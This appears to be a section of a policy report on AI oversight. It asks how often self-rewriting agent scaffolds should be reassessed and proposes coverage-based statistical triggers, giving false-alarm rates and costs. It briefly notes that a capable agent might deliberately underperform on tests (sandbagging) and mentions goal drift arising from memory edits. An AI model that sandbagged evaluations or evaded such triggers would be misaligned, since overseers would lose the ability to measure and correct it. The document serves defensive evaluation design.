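Regular retesting detects gains from a better scaffold as readily as gains from a better model, if the testers use current scaffolds. Nobody has to predict the gain or find its cause. With tests every six months, a change made at a random time goes untested for three months on average. A Darwin Gödel Machine run takes two weeks, so an agent could complete about six runs in that time.

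Testing more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic found that this schedule led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, so it doubled the interval to six months. Some of the early tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. This problem is particularly serious for scaffold changes, because a hurried test with a weak scaffold would miss the gain it was meant to find.

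Reviewing the results also takes time and judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the company's models as of July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access to private data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A self-rewriting agent might be very different after sixteen weeks, even though that is not slow for a review of this kind.

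### Triggers tied to the scaffold

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to track whether a scaffold is expanding itself. A loop that only makes more attempts with the same tools would need less attention than one that writes its own tools or changes how it divides tasks. If a loop does either of these, a change to its scaffold could trigger a new assessment.

Auditors can already compare two versions of a scaffold in Inspect, the UK institute's testing framework, because it represents a scaffold as a versioned list of components, including its tools and its sandbox. But Inspect does not record whether an agent gained new abilities while a task was running, so its records don't distinguish an agent that writes a tool halfway through a test from one that doesn't.

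One objection to requiring a full assessment after every edit is that it would cause false alarms. If an agent adopted 100 edits in three months and two of them mattered, 98 of the assessments would be unnecessary. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accept that their criterion errs toward false alarms, because an agent's reachable set can grow without its performance taking off. A rule that covered only new tools, permissions and models would cause fewer alarms, but it would not cover notes and instructions, which caused most of the goal changes in the experiments on memory. It would also not cover an operator letting the same scaffold run ten times as long.

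A trigger based on measured performance avoids having to decide which edits matter. The operator would regularly run the agent on a set of test tasks, allowing several attempts at each, and record its coverage, which is the share of tasks solved at least once. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues use coverage as a stand-in for the reachable set in their proposed experiment. A large enough rise in coverage would trigger a full assessment.

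If an agent's true coverage is 20%, each weekly check uses 200 fresh tasks, and the alarm goes off at 25% or more, chance alone will trigger it about 5% of the time, or two to three times a year. Raising the threshold to 30% nearly eliminates false alarms, but if the agent's coverage really rises to 30%, each check will detect the change only about half the time. That is probably acceptable, since the next check is a week away. With ten attempts per task, each check takes 2,000 runs. At $1 per run, weekly checks would cost about $104,000 a year, which a leading developer could easily afford but most of its customers could not. Monthly checks would cost $24,000 a year.

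Coverage measures only capability. An operator would need separate tests for refusals and goal drift, and those also require many tasks to detect small changes. A capable agent might also deliberately do badly on a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as an area for further research. Even so, using a quick coverage check to decide when to run a full assessment looks more practical than running a full assessment after every edit, and it can prompt one sooner than a six-month schedule would.

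A scaffold-side trigger would work best where the developer runs the agent. When a customer runs it, the developer receives the text of each call to the model but may never see the code that produced the call, the tools that act on the reply or the other models involved. If the customer has downloaded the weights, the developer sees nothing. In these cases the trigger would have to apply to the operator. The Commission's one-third rule already places duties on companies that modify a model, but it measures modification in training computation, and a rule for self-rewriting agents would need a different measure, such as coverage. Operators would also need suitable test tasks. These are easy to find for software repair, but testing for biological weapons risk would require detailed questions about making such weapons, which few people would want to give to every company that runs an agent.
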